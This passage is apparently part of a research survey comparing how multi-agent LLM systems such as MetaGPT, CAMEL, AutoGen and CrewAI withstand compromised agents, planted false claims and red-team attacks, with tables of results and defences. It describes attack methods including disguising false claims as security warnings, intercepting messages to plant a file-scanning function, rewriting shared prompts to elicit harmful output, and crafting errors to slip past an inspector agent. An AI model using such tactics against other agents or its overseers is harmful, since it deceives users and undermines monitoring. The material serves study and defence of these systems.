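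In Self-collaboration and MetaGPT, only one agent writes the code. When that agent is faulty, the next agent has no other program to choose, so it has to find and repair the errors. In MAD, the fault is in only one of the two agents that produce answers, so the experiment would probably favour MAD whatever the direction of the messages.

AgentVerse helps test whether redundancy matters most, because it is hierarchical but has a single solver, which was the faulty agent. If it does, AgentVerse's results should be closer to the pipelines' than to MAD's. On code they were, at least in points lost. AgentVerse's critic agents may explain why it kept a larger share of its clean score than the pipelines did.

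The comparison would be fairer if MetaGPT had two engineers, one of them faulty, and the tester chose between their programs. It would also be fairer to make MAD's judge faulty instead of a debater. A hostile judge could ignore both debaters, so MAD might then do as badly as any pipeline. The main experiment tests neither case, nor does it test a faulty orchestrator that controls who receives which messages.

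An agent's position can matter a great deal even when the topology stays the same. In Ju and colleagues' number game, an insider at the centre of a star network almost eliminated agreement, but an insider at the edge did no harm. Placing the same false claim at a hub and at a leaf of one network is therefore a better way to measure the effect of position.

The systems also differ in their prompts, number of agents and tools. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this mixes the effects of structure with those of prompt design. They chose two systems per class partly to average out such differences, but two is a small number, and on three of the four tasks the linear and flat classes have only one system each.

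The ranking also leaves out AutoGen, self-consistency and every debate system except MAD, because the study did not test them. MAD's result does not apply to the method of Du and colleagues, in which honest agents revise their own answers and then vote. An altered message also threatens a debate less than a persuader does, because the debater whose message was altered is still honest and does not set out to defend the error.

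### The Challenger and the Inspector

Huang and colleagues tried two defences, each modelled on one of their fault-injection methods. The Challenger adds a warning to every agent's profile that a hostile agent is taking part, with an instruction to check each message before doing its own job. The Inspector is an extra agent that reads every message and rewrites those that seem to contain deliberate errors. Huang and colleagues tested both defences on Self-collaboration and CAMEL, using the code task.

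| System and fault | No repair | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-collaboration, no fault | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Self-collaboration, rewritten profile | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Self-collaboration, altered messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |
| CAMEL, no fault | 62.2 | 62.2 | 61.0 | 63.8 |
| CAMEL, rewritten profile | 32.5 | 43.5 | 41.8 | 48.7 |
| CAMEL, altered messages | 29.3 | 40.2 | 44.2 | 48.6 |

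The abstract says that the repairs recover up to 96.4% of errors. The figure is actually the share of the lost score that Self-collaboration regained with both repairs after a rewritten profile:

(75.0 − 43.3) / (76.2 − 43.3) = 31.7 / 32.9 = 96.4%.

This is the best of the four results. Self-collaboration regained 93% of its loss after altered messages, but CAMEL regained only 55% and 59% of its losses and remained more than 13 points below its clean score. Huang and colleagues describe the recovery more modestly in their conference slides, as partial.

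The tester in Self-collaboration may explain the difference. It works after the coder and produces the final output, so a tester allowed to challenge the code can also correct it. In CAMEL, the user agent can object, but the faulty assistant still writes the next version.

Neither repair was clearly better. The Challenger did better for Self-collaboration with altered messages and for CAMEL with a rewritten profile, and the Inspector did better in the other two cases.

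The repairs barely reduced accuracy when no agent was faulty. By contrast, Berdoz and colleagues found that just mentioning that some agents might be hostile made honest groups less likely to agree. The difference probably comes from the tasks, since a coder and a tester can settle a disagreement by checking the program, while agents choosing an arbitrary number have nothing to check.

The experiments don't test a compromised Inspector. Because the Inspector can rewrite every message, an adversary who controlled it would have more power than one who controlled the coder. The faulty agents were also made without knowledge of the repairs. An adversary who knew that an Inspector was looking for deliberate errors could choose ones that look like ordinary mistakes.

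### Newer models and later tests

Moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o halved the flat systems' loss from altered messages but more than doubled the linear systems' loss from a rewritten profile. A more capable model is better at both finding and hiding errors, and which effect is larger seems to depend on the system. Huang and colleagues say in their discussion of limitations that they don't expect other models to give very different results, but these differences give some reason for doubt.

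Later work has extended fault injection to other kinds of failure. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) focuses on communication failures between agents, and describes other fault-injection tools that alter a model's responses or simulate failures in the tools an agent uses. These faults resemble accidental failures more than deliberate attacks.

*MA-Mesh* (2026) overlaps more with the original comparison. It proposes a system that repairs itself and tests it against MetaGPT, AgentVerse, Du and colleagues' debate method, and the Challenger and Inspector used together. The tasks are also harder and include long software projects, GAIA (a benchmark of tool use) and the graduate-level questions of GPQA-Diamond. But the injected faults are random. The researchers shut agents down without warning, or replace, delete and shuffle parts of their prompts and messages. A shuffled message is easier to notice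 than a loop that starts one step late, so a system that handles random damage well could still miss a carefully placed error.

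## Tracing one false claim through six frameworks

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used carefully placed errors instead of random ones. They planted one false claim in a multi-agent system and recorded which agents adopted it. An agent counted as adopting the claim if its output stated the claim or depended on it, but not if it mentioned the claim only to reject it. Fault injection shows how far the final score falls, while this method also shows the route an error takes.

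The study used six frameworks, two in each of three topologies. MetaGPT and LangChain, a toolkit for linking calls to language models, ran as chains of four roles. CrewAI and LangGraph, two toolkits for building teams of agents, ran as stars, each with a manager or supervisor at the hub and three workers around it. AutoGen and CAMEL ran as meshes in which three agents shared one conversation.

### A model of the spread

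The model resembles those used for epidemics. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i holds the claim in round t. The transmission rate β is the probability that an agent holding the claim passes it to a given reader in one round. The recovery rate δ is the probability that an agent holding it drops it in one round. Then

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − Πⱼ(1 − βsⱼ(t))],

where j runs over the agents whose messages agent i reads. The first term covers agents that keep the claim. The product is the probability that nobody passes it to agent i, so the square bracket is the probability that at least one agent does.

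While the claim is still rare, the bracket is close to β times the sum of the sⱼ. Adoption then tends to change by a factor of about 1 − δ + βρ per round, where ρ is the spectral radius of the communication graph, or the size of the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records which agents read which. Adoption grows if βρ is greater than δ.

In a mesh of five agents, each agent reads the other four. If all five hold the claim with the same small probability x, each gains 4βx and loses δx, so ρ is 4. In a two-way star with one hub and four leaves, ρ is only 2. If the hub holds the claim with probability 2x and each leaf with probability x, the hub gains 4βx and each leaf gains 2βx, so every agent gains 2β times its current probability. With invented values of β = 0.1 and δ = 0.3, adoption grows by 10% a round in the mesh and shrinks by 10% a round in the star.

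A one-way chain needs separate treatment because a claim only has to reach the last agent once, and doesn't need to keep growing. Messages never return to an earlier agent, so all the eigenvalues of the chain's matrix are zero, and the condition predicts that the claim will die out whenever δ is above zero, even if every agent passes it on. If each agent writes once, the claim gets from the first of n agents to the last with probability βⁿ⁻¹, which is the earlier pipeline formula with β in place of 1 − c. For LangChain, Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.985 from attacks on four agents, which gives 95.6%. The claim reached the final output in 96.1% of those attacks, but this is not an independent test of the formula because the estimate of β comes from the same runs.

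In a separate calibration, groups of five agents passed on a random codeword. The best-fitting β was 0.92 in the chain, 0.67 in the star and 0.37 in the mesh, while δ never exceeded 0.025. With recovery this rare, almost any network with two-way communication meets the condition for growth, so the condition is little help in judging which network is safer. The model also treats β as a property of the agents, but β varied by a factor of 2.5 across topologies, so it probably absorbs some of the network's effect. Copying a meaningless codeword also differs from believing a claim. When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to real attacks, its typical error was about 17 percentage points.

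### Spread through chains, stars and meshes

For the main test of spread, the researchers wrote an outdated notice about a moved data source into one agent's system prompt. In the chains, the claim advanced one role at a time. In the stars, it spread to the workers once the hub adopted it. In the meshes, all three agents held it within three steps, about the time three agents need to take one turn each.

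The claim reached every agent in five of the six frameworks and an average of 89.2% of agents in the sixth, LangChain. Several of these teams had a reviewer or QA role, which did not stop it. However, the first agent was almost certain to adopt the claim, because agents are supposed to trust their own system prompts. The test shows how the other agents treat a claim that one agent already accepts.

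In the stars, a notice given to the hub reached 100% of agents in both frameworks, while one given to a worker reached 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. The two lower figures are surprising because the compromised worker, as one of four agents, would alone account for 25% if it always repeated the claim. Either the worker often failed to repeat it, perhaps because the supervisor never called on it, or the researchers left it out of the count. Some of the gap between hub and worker may therefore come from how often each agent gets to speak.

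*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) finds a similar pattern in groups that have settled on a convention. In every condition, the share of agents needed to overturn the convention was lowest, or tied for lowest, when those agents were hubs.

Xie and colleagues also argue that a false claim becomes harder to correct over time. In MetaGPT, the claim had contaminated an average of 1.0 rounds when they intervened at the second step and 3.9 when they intervened at the sixth. This number rises with time almost by definition. It shows how much work someone would have to redo, but it doesn't show whether late corrections fail more often.

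### Bare claims and disguised claims

In a second experiment, the adversary could not change any agent's instructions and inserted a single message instead. The message either gave the false claim on its own or presented it as a routine instruction or a security warning. The tasks were data analysis, competition maths and school science questions, with 60 runs for each combination of framework, task and presentation. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the final output contained the claim, as a range over the three kinds of task.

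| Framework | Topology | Bare claim | Routine instruction | Security warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Chain | 0–3.3 | 85.0–96.7 | 100 |
| MetaGPT | Chain | 5.0–46.7 | 98.3–100 | 76.7–96.7 |
| AutoGen | Mesh | Near 0 | 95.0–100 | 98.3–100 |
| CAMEL | Mesh | Near 0 | 100 | 98.3–100 |
| CrewAI | Star | Up to 3.3 | 31.7–51.7 | 33.3–46.7 |
| LangGraph | Star | Up to 11.7 | 100 | 98.3–100 |

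How the false claim was presented mattered far more than the framework's topology. The agents ignored most bare claims, except in MetaGPT on maths, where nearly half succeeded. Disguised claims had average success rates of 94% to 100% in five frameworks, which covered all three topologies, but only 42% in CrewAI, even though it has the same star topology as LangGraph. Xie and colleagues suggest that the way CrewAI coordinates and routes messages explains the difference, but they did not isolate the cause.

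These rates do not show that the agents abandoned something they knew. The planted claims concerned matters such as which data source or software package to use. An agent can know from training that 1900 was not a leap year, but not whether a project has moved its files. The agents' tools for loading data, calculating and looking up scientific facts would probably not have revealed whether a notice was genuine, so the agents had only its presentation to go on. A cooperative colleague might reasonably have followed it too.

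The debaters that Amayuelas and colleagues studied failed in a different way, by giving up correct answers they had already worked out. A better model might resist that kind of persuasion, but an agent can't work out where a file is by reasoning alone. The system needs a trusted record to check such claims against.

### A defence that keeps a record of claims

The defence in *From Spark to Fire* supplies such a record. A program intercepts each message, and a language model splits it into single claims. A smaller model then compares each claim with a record of confirmed claims. The program passes on claims that the record supports, and if a claim contradicts the record, the program returns it to the sender for correction. It handles the remaining, uncertain claims in one of three modes. The fast mode passes them on with a warning label, the balanced mode checks those from hubs, and the strict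 mode checks them all against a knowledge base.

Xie and colleagues tested the defence on MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph. They report that its fast mode kept the claim out of the final output in an average of at least 89% of runs. However, a third of the fast-mode runs used bare claims, which usually fail even without the defence. The first two columns below exclude bare claims. The costs are averages over all runs that ended with a usable output free of the false claim.

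| Defence | Disguised claim kept out (%) | Kept out, with usable output (%) | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim record, fast | 86 | 84 | 21,227 | 150 |
| Claim record, balanced | 90 | 89 | 30,844 | 180 |
| Claim record, strict | 93 | 91 | 57,610 | 218 |
| Agents review their own messages | 6 | 6 | 12,749 | 92 |
| AGrail, which screens whole messages | 69 | 1 | 19,902 | 99 |
| Guard on handoffs between agents | 68 | 2 | 13,323 | 65 |

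An undefended run used about 7,400 tokens and took 41 seconds. The strict mode used roughly eight times as many tokens and took roughly five times as long, and it improved on the fast mode by seven percentage points. AGrail and the handoff guard kept many claims out, but mostly by leaving the system without a usable result. Results also varied between frameworks. In LangGraph, the fast mode stopped only 58.3% of claims disguised as routine instructions, and no mode stopped more than 76.7% of those disguised as security warnings.

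Detecting a false claim was not enough to stop it. With detection but without the steps that block or return a claim, the system kept the false claim out of only 3.1% of outputs, compared with 2.2% with no defence.

The comparison with the other defences is uneven, because the claim record had a knowledge base that the researchers built themselves, while the others had only the task and its data. An agent reviewing its own message has nothing to compare a notice with, so its 6% is unsurprising. The result shows the value of a trusted source more than that of tracing claims. In a real deployment, someone would have to keep that source complete and prevent the adversary from editing it.

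### When all agents have the same job

*NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested claims that agents could judge for themselves. Six agents answered a question, read their neighbours' answers and revised their own, for ten rounds in all. One of them always defended a wrong answer. There was no final decision-maker. The table gives the honest agents' average accuracy after the last round, in per cent, for agents running on GPT-4o-mini.

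| Topology | Facts: no attacker | Facts: one attacker | Common sense: no attacker | Common sense: one attacker | Maths: no attacker | Maths: one attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way chain | 93.7 | 84.2 | 65.8 | 65.4 | 87.6 | 83.7 |
| Ring | 91.8 | 78.2 | 64.3 | 61.4 | 88.8 | 83.9 |
| Tree | 92.6 | 75.0 | 62.9 | 57.5 | 87.6 | 83.0 |
| Star | 92.9 | 66.8 | 66.7 | 53.5 | 89.4 | 84.8 |
| Mesh | 93.5 | 80.4 | 63.8 | 58.3 | 89.4 | 85.8 |

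With one attacker, the star topology lost 26 percentage points on simple facts and the chain lost 9.5. On maths, every topology lost between 3.5 and 5 points, so the shape of the network hardly mattered.

The mesh does not fit Yu and colleagues' conclusion that more connected networks are more vulnerable. It has the most connections, but under attack its accuracy on facts fell only half as much as the star's, and it had the highest accuracy on maths. The mesh would also be the most dangerous network under the spreading model, but in that model honest agents never argue back. In the mesh, each honest agent hears from the attacker and four honest colleagues, who can supply the correct answer.

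The star in this study also seems to have extra connections. Yu and colleagues give it an efficiency score of 0.833, a measure of how short the paths between agents are. That value fits a hub whose five leaves also form a ring, while a pure star would score 0.667. With the attacker at the hub of that network, each honest agent would receive messages from only three agents, including the attacker.

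Moving the attacker made little difference. On the common-sense questions, final accuracy in the star was 53.5% with the attacker at the centre and 55.5% with it at the edge. Moving it within the chain or the tree changed the result by about two points or less, while the chain and the star differed by 12 points. Topology therefore mattered more than position here, unlike in LangGraph and CrewAI. The likely reason is that the hub neither chose who spoke nor wrote the final answer, and the leaves could probably talk to each other without it.

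The backbone model mattered even more. With Claude 3 Haiku, accuracy on facts fell from about 78% to 28.6% in the chain and from 76% to 9.4% in the star. The safest network of Haiku agents did much worse than the least safe network of GPT-4o-mini agents. The model also affected which falsehoods spread. When the attacker defended stereotypes, honest GPT-4o-mini agents still rejected at least 99.8% of them after ten rounds, but the rejection rate for Llama 3.1 70B agents fell from about 96% to about 70%.

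### When one agent writes the final answer

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Train Locally, Learn Together*, placed a compromised agent in different positions in two designs, a chain and a hierarchy, where the last agent writes the answer. In the chain, a Solver answers, a Verifier looks for errors, a Corrector repairs them and a Decider issues the result. In the hierarchy, three Analysers work separately and a Synthesiser combines their work. All the agents ran on Qwen3-8B, and the compromised one used a version altered to rarely refuse harmful requests. The researchers sent 159 such requests and counted harmful final answers.

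| Compromised agent | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Chain: none | 17.6 |
| Chain: Solver | 42.8 |
| Chain: Verifier | 19.5 |
| Chain: Corrector | 20.8 |
| Chain: Decider | 18.9 |
| Hierarchy: none | 19.5 |
| Hierarchy: one Analyser | 22.6–27.0 |
| Hierarchy: Synthesiser | 52.8 |

The most damaging position was the first agent in the chain but the last in the hierarchy. The chain result differs from the earlier pipeline arithmetic, in which the last agent is always the most dangerous because nobody checks its work. That arithmetic applies to an agent that sets out to cause harm, whereas the altered Decider only lacks the tendency to refuse, so it may simply pass on a refusal from the other agents. The Solver writes a complete answer that the others work from. An agent's job can therefore matter as much as its place in the sequence. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences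 between the later agents in the chain mean little.

The paper's main subject is a way to train the agents jointly while each keeps its own training data. This training reduced harmful answers to 25.2% in the chain with a compromised Solver and 26.4% in the hierarchy with a compromised Synthesiser. But it included the compromised agent, and an adversary who controlled that agent would have no reason to allow this.

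A trading system is the clearest case of a last agent with too much power. In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, Na, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked a team of analysts, researchers, a trader and a risk manager that decided each day whether to buy, sell or hold an asset. An attack succeeded on a given day if it changed the decision to the one the adversary wanted. Attacks on the risk manager, who makes the final decision, succeeded 95.5% of the time when the target was to sell and 98.9% when it was to buy. Attacks on the other roles succeeded between 13.8% and 53.3% of the time. The trader, who acts just before the risk manager, was the hardest to exploit.

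As Na and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison does not isolate the effect of position, because each role faced a different kind of attack. A changed decision was also a poor measure of financial harm. The typical successful attack on the risk manager had no effect on the portfolio's final value, probably because an order to buy does nothing when the money is already invested.

The study's second experiment is better for judging topology because it attacked the same analyst throughout and varied only how three analysts' reports were turned into a decision. The table shows the percentage of decisions that changed.

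| Model, attacked analyst and target | Majority vote | Analysts revise, then one agent decides | Reports pass along a line | One agent reads all reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, market, sell | 0.3 | 7.4 | 24.0 | 55.7 |
| GPT-4.1, news, buy | 44.2 | 14.2 | 41.6 | 23.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, news, sell | 4.1 | 29.0 | 23.2 | 16.7 |

Topology had a large effect, but no design was consistently the safest. Voting nearly eliminated the first attack but did worst against the second, because of the same narrow margin that makes self-consistency easy to overturn. On 44.6% of the days in the second row, at least one honest analyst already favoured buying, so one compromised vote could complete a two-of-three majority.

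### A faulty worker and a faulty head

These results seem to conflict with Huang and colleagues' finding that hierarchical systems lose the least, at 5.5 points compared with 10.5 for flat systems and 23.7 for linear ones. The position of the faulty agent explains most of the conflict. Huang and colleagues tested hierarchies with a faulty worker and an honest head, while in the hub tests the faulty agent was at the top. When Xie and colleagues made a worker faulty instead, their star-shaped systems also contained the fault well.

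*Train Locally, Learn Together* reports both results from one experiment. Compromising an Analyser in the hierarchy raised the rate of harmful answers by an average of 5.7 percentage points, while compromising the chain's Solver raised it by 25.2. This matches the ranking of Huang and colleagues, who also put the fault in the agent that writes the chain's first full answer. Compromising the hierarchy's Synthesiser instead raised the rate by 33.3 points, making the hierarchy worse than the chain.

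If the adversary were equally likely to control any of the four agents, the average increase would be 12.6 points in the hierarchy and 7.9 in the chain. These figures come from single runs on harmful requests, so their sizes may not carry over to wrong answers or to other models. But they show that the ranking can reverse without any change to either design. A hierarchy therefore protects well against a compromised agent mainly when its head is much harder to compromise than its workers.

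## Red-team studies of harmful output in role-playing and debate frameworks

Red-team studies, in which researchers attack a system to find its weaknesses, mostly test whether agents keep refusing harmful requests. An agent may be quite capable of writing malware, and the main obstacle is its training to refuse. Passing on a false claim is a different failure, because the agent usually cannot tell that the claim is false. A system that resists wrong answers can therefore still do badly in red-team studies.

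Dividing work among roles can make agents less likely to refuse harmful requests. When a manager agent sends a specification to an engineer agent, the request resembles a normal part of the engineer's job more than a suspicious request from a stranger. Once one agent complies, its output becomes part of the next agent's context and sets a precedent for complying.

Splitting a task between agents can also hide the harm. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, gave computer-operating agents 300 tasks with innocent instructions and a hidden danger, such as a scam website. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did something harmful in 73.0% of the tasks when it worked alone and in 92.7% when a GPT-5 orchestrator gave it instructions one step at a time. The rate also rose when Claude filled both roles, so using a different model as orchestrator does not explain the increase. However,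 the team could take up to 25 steps and the single agent only 15, which may explain some of the increase.

### Early attacks on role-playing teams

In *Evil Geniuses*, Tian, Yang and colleagues (2023) made one of the earliest comparisons by attacking CAMEL, MetaGPT and ChatDev, a simulated software company that takes a project through design, coding, testing and documentation. For this comparison, they rewrote the system description that all the agents share, rather than compromising one agent, and then sent harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of requests that the system did not explicitly refuse, and the percentages that produced partly or fully harmful content.

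| System | Agents | Not refused | Partly harmful | Fully harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 1 | 88.9 | 41.7 | 15.3 |
| CAMEL, GPT-3.5 | 2 | 94.4 | 34.7 | 29.2 |
| MetaGPT, GPT-3.5 | 5 | 98.6 | 47.2 | 31.9 |
| ChatDev, GPT-3.5 | 7 | 98.6 | 51.4 | 40.3 |
| GPT-4 alone | 1 | 61.1 | 30.6 | 20.8 |
| ChatDev, GPT-4 | 7 | 87.5 | 43.1 | 38.9 |

Tian and colleagues conclude that more agents make a system more vulnerable. The teams produced fully harmful content at least about twice as often as a single model, but attacks on teams had ten steps in which to succeed, compared with five for attacks on a single model. The frameworks also differ in much more than their number of agents. The percentages are consistent with a set of 72 questions, so the gap between CAMEL and MetaGPT in the last column would be only two questions.

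### A ranking that changes with the measure

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested CAMEL, AutoGen, MetaGPT and AutoGPT (an early program that sets its own goals and plans how to reach them). All four ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 200 ordinary tasks and 659 dangerous ones. The strongest attack altered both the user's message and the system prompt. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which any agent behaved dangerously at any point (process danger) and the percentage in which all agents did so in the first round (joint danger).

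| Framework | Ordinary tasks: any agent | Ordinary tasks: all agents | Dangerous tasks: any agent | Dangerous tasks: all agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMEL | 98.0 | 40.3 | 96.8 | 32.3 |
| AutoGen | 100.0 | 51.0 | 97.7 | 13.6 |
| MetaGPT | 57.0 | 2.1 | 80.8 | 33.4 |
| AutoGPT | 94.9 | 66.8 | 95.3 | 73.6 |

MetaGPT looks by far the safest on ordinary tasks. On dangerous tasks, AutoGen has the lowest joint danger rate, and MetaGPT's rate is about the same as CAMEL's. When the attack altered only the user's message, the order changed again, with joint danger rates of 5.5% for CAMEL, 16.3% for MetaGPT and 25.5% for AutoGen.

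Zhang and colleagues suggest that AutoGen did well on dangerous tasks because all its agents read the request directly, which triggered their safety training. Its joint danger was almost four times as high on ordinary tasks, where nothing in the request itself gave the agents a reason to refuse.

The comparison is also uneven because CAMEL and AutoGen ran for three rounds, while MetaGPT and AutoGPT ran for only one. This difference alone could produce a large gap in process danger between equally safe agents. If every message had an independent 30% chance of being dangerous, AutoGen's two agents, writing six messages over three rounds, would produce at least one dangerous message 88% of the time. Three MetaGPT agents writing one message each would do so 66% of the time.

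Leaving out MetaGPT's engineer and QA engineer also skews the comparison. Including them could only have raised the rate for at least one agent and lowered the rate for all agents, so MetaGPT's true rank among the four frameworks is unknown.

The choice of model mattered more than the choice among CAMEL, AutoGen and MetaGPT. With the same AutoGen set-up and a smaller set of ordinary tasks, the joint danger rate in the last round was 0% for GPT-4 Turbo, 58.3% for an earlier version of GPT-4 and 90.0% for the open model Vicuna-13B.

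Zhang and colleagues tested several defences on the same AutoGen set-up. A GPT-4 filter on the user's message caught 95.0% of the attacks with dangerous tasks, but only 16.7% of those with ordinary tasks. With ordinary tasks, adding an agent that criticised dangerous replies reduced how often all agents behaved dangerously in the last round, from 45.0% to 15.0% of cases, though at least one agent still behaved dangerously in every case.

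The most effective defence gave each agent a psychological questionnaire before it acted and rewrote the system prompt of any agent with a worrying score. It reduced process danger on ordinary tasks from 100% to 21.6% and joint danger to zero. It works only if the defender can edit the compromised agent's instructions, so it would not help against an agent that an outsider runs.

### Altered messages and the position of the target

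*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack that left every agent's original instructions intact. A hostile model intercepted the messages sent to one agent and gave that agent new instructions. The attack succeeded if the final output contained a planted behaviour or, in a separate test, if the system refused to help. These outcomes differ from the harmful text in the earlier studies, although on coding tasks the planted behaviour was an unwanted function that scanned the user's files. By default, all agents ran on GPT-4o.

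In this study, He and colleagues built the same four topologies in AutoGen and CAMEL, so they compared the frameworks more fairly than Zhang and colleagues did. Averaged over the topologies, the planted function appeared in about 91% of HumanEval programs in each framework. On biology questions, where the attacker tried to change the letter of the answer, the average success rate was 57.3% in AutoGen and 62.8% in CAMEL. Within AutoGen, the success rate on these questions ranged from 40.7% in a tree to 93.1% in a chain. In a mesh, it rose from 43.9% to 95.3% when the attacker intercepted messages to the third speaker instead of the second.

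In MetaGPT, the planted function appeared in 75.7% to 98.3% of HumanEval programs, depending on the target, and in every program for a set of software projects. Testing the requested function offers little protection, because the planted code doesn't stop that function from working.

A later study of ChatDev found almost the opposite of what Tian and colleagues had found when they compromised its agents one at a time. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that ChatDev did not refuse in their study, and the percentage of HumanEval programs that contained the planted function in the later study.

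| Target in ChatDev | Harmful request not refused | Planted function in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Chief product officer | 80.6 | 0.0 |
| Chief executive | 75.0 | 0.0 |
| Chief technology officer | 68.1 | 52.7 |
| Programmer | 6.9 | 60.1 |
| Reviewer | 0.0 | Not tested |

The reversal probably comes from the attackers' different goals. A harmful request has to get past the agents that decide what the company will build. If they are honest and refuse, the project stops, and a compromised programmer never receives the work. To plant a function in a harmless project, the attacker needs an agent that handles the code. The two studies also used different models and methods, so their exact percentages are not comparable.

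### Harmful requests in a debate

In *Amplified Vulnerabilities*, Qi, Zou and colleagues (2025) studied attacks by the user, who submitted harmful requests to four debate designs. None of the agents was compromised. One design was Liang and colleagues' MAD, called Multi-Persona in this study, and another was based on AgentVerse. The other two were Exchange of Thoughts, in which two agents exchange ideas and a third combines them, and ChatEval, in which a member of the public, a critic and a scientist speak in turn.

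The study used GPT-4o, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and DeepSeek-V3, and GPT-4o scored each reply from 1 (least harmful) to 5. The researchers sent each request both in plain form and rewritten to suit a debate among roles. The table gives averages over the four models and two sets of requests.

| Design | Plain: worst message | Plain: final answer | Rewritten: worst message | Rewritten: final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
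| Single agent | 1.22 | 1.22 | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| MAD | 3.43 | 2.20 | 4.57 | 3.73 |
| Exchange of Thoughts | 2.66 | 1.59 | 4.08 | 2.78 |
| ChatEval | 2.44 | 1.61 | 4.39 | 3.05 |
| AgentVerse | 3.40 | 2.62 | 4.35 | 3.45 |

Across the four designs, rewriting raised the worst-message score by between 28.14% and 80.34% in relative terms. The abstract describes this range as an increase in harmfulness "from 28.14% to 80.34%", which reads like a rise from the first figure to the second.

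Comparing a debate with a single agent by their worst messages is misleading, since a group writes more messages and so has more chances to write a harmful one. Comparing final answers is fairer. The debates' final answers were also more harmful than the single agent's, but for rewritten requests the gap was only 0.18 points for Exchange of Thoughts, compared with 1.13 for MAD.

Roles seem to cause some of the harm before any discussion begins. In most configurations, the agents' first-round replies were already more harmful than a single agent's, and they generally got worse in later rounds. AgentVerse usually finished in one round, so repeated discussion can't explain its high scores.

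### When discussion restrains and when it amplifies

Chern, Fan and Liu (2024), in *Combating Adversarial Attacks with Multi-Agent Debate*, found that a less harmful partner can make a harmful agent's replies less toxic. They gave pairs of agents 100 hostile prompts from a public collection and let them revise their replies twice after reading each other's. A classifier scored each reply's toxicity from 0 to 1. The harmful Llama 2 agent used a version of the model that had lost most of its safeguards through further training.

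| Agent | First reply | After two revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful Llama 2, revising alone | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Harmful Llama 2, with a harmless partner | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| The harmless partner, also Llama 2 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Harmful Davinci, with a neutral partner | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| The neutral partner, also Davinci | 0.20 | 0.67 |

Both pairs started with an average toxicity of about 0.44, but the Llama pair fell to 0.39 and the Davinci pair rose to 0.75. The harmless Llama agent was explicitly instructed to be harmless, while the neutral Davinci agent simply answered the question. That may explain why the Llama agent mostly resisted its partner's influence and the Davinci agent did not. The models probably matter too, because two harmful Llama agents also became less toxic together, by about as much as one harmful Llama agent revising alone. On a second measure of toxicity, the harmless Llama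 agent's score barely changed.

*RedDebate* (Asad, Obadinma et al., 2025) tested debate with no compromised agent. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, three small models gave unsafe answers 38.7% of the time when they answered once, 32.9% when each revised alone and 28.8% across all three rounds of debate. Adding an agent that questioned the others' reasoning lowered the debate figure to 21.0%.

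Larger models also improved. Between the first and third rounds, the unsafe share fell from 5.5% to 0.5% for Grok-4, from 28.3% to 2.5% for the full-size DeepSeek R1 and from 9.0% to 1.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. There was no matching test in which these models revised alone, so the debate may not account for all of the improvement.

The earlier formula for one round of debate explains part of the apparent contradiction between these results and those of Qi and colleagues. When nearly all replies are already safe, there are few unsafe ones to correct, and debate can do little except make safe ones unsafe. In one of Qi and colleagues' two sets, GPT-4o without debate had the lowest possible average harmfulness score for plain requests. The small models in *RedDebate* had much more room to improve.

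Grok-4 started with few unsafe replies and still improved, so the task given to the agents must matter as well. Asad and colleagues had the agents examine the safety of each other's answers. The roles in *Amplified Vulnerabilities* mainly asked agents to develop, criticise or combine answers, and a critic may then treat a refusal as an incomplete answer. Requiring agents to disagree carries a similar risk. In *RedDebate*, the design that produced the most changes from safe to unsafe had one agent reject every reply and another support it, whether or not the reply was safe.

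### CAMEL, AutoGen and MetaGPT across studies and on newer models

No ranking of AutoGen, CAMEL and MetaGPT holds across the studies. CAMEL did slightly better than MetaGPT in *Evil Geniuses*, which did not include AutoGen. In tests by Zhang et al., each framework had the lowest joint danger under at least one combination of task and attack. He et al. found almost no difference between AutoGen and CAMEL on code, and MetaGPT's results were above or below theirs depending on which agent was the target.

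Newer tests cover only parts of this comparison. *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI* (2025) ran 13 attacks on five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in AutoGen and CrewAI. The refusal rate was 52.3% in AutoGen and 30.8% in CrewAI. The study did not include CAMEL or MetaGPT.

Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*, come closer to the case of one compromised agent. They told one agent to keep doing its job while manipulating the others into a specific harmful act, and repeated this with each agent as the adversary. Their systems included a debate based on Du and colleagues' method and a small software company inspired by MetaGPT and ChatDev, in which all messages pass through a chief executive agent. The table shows the percentage of harmful acts that at least one of the adversaries caused.

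| Model | Software company | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38.8 | 57.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2 | 51.9 |
| Qwen3 | 30.3 | 13.0 |

The software company was twice as vulnerable with GPT-4.1 as with GPT-4o-mini, a less capable model. The debate was safer than the company with GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 but more dangerous with GPT-4o-mini. The company's agents could damage files or write malicious code, while the debaters had no tools and could only spread falsehoods or distrust.

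## Benchmarks in which agents read documents and use tools

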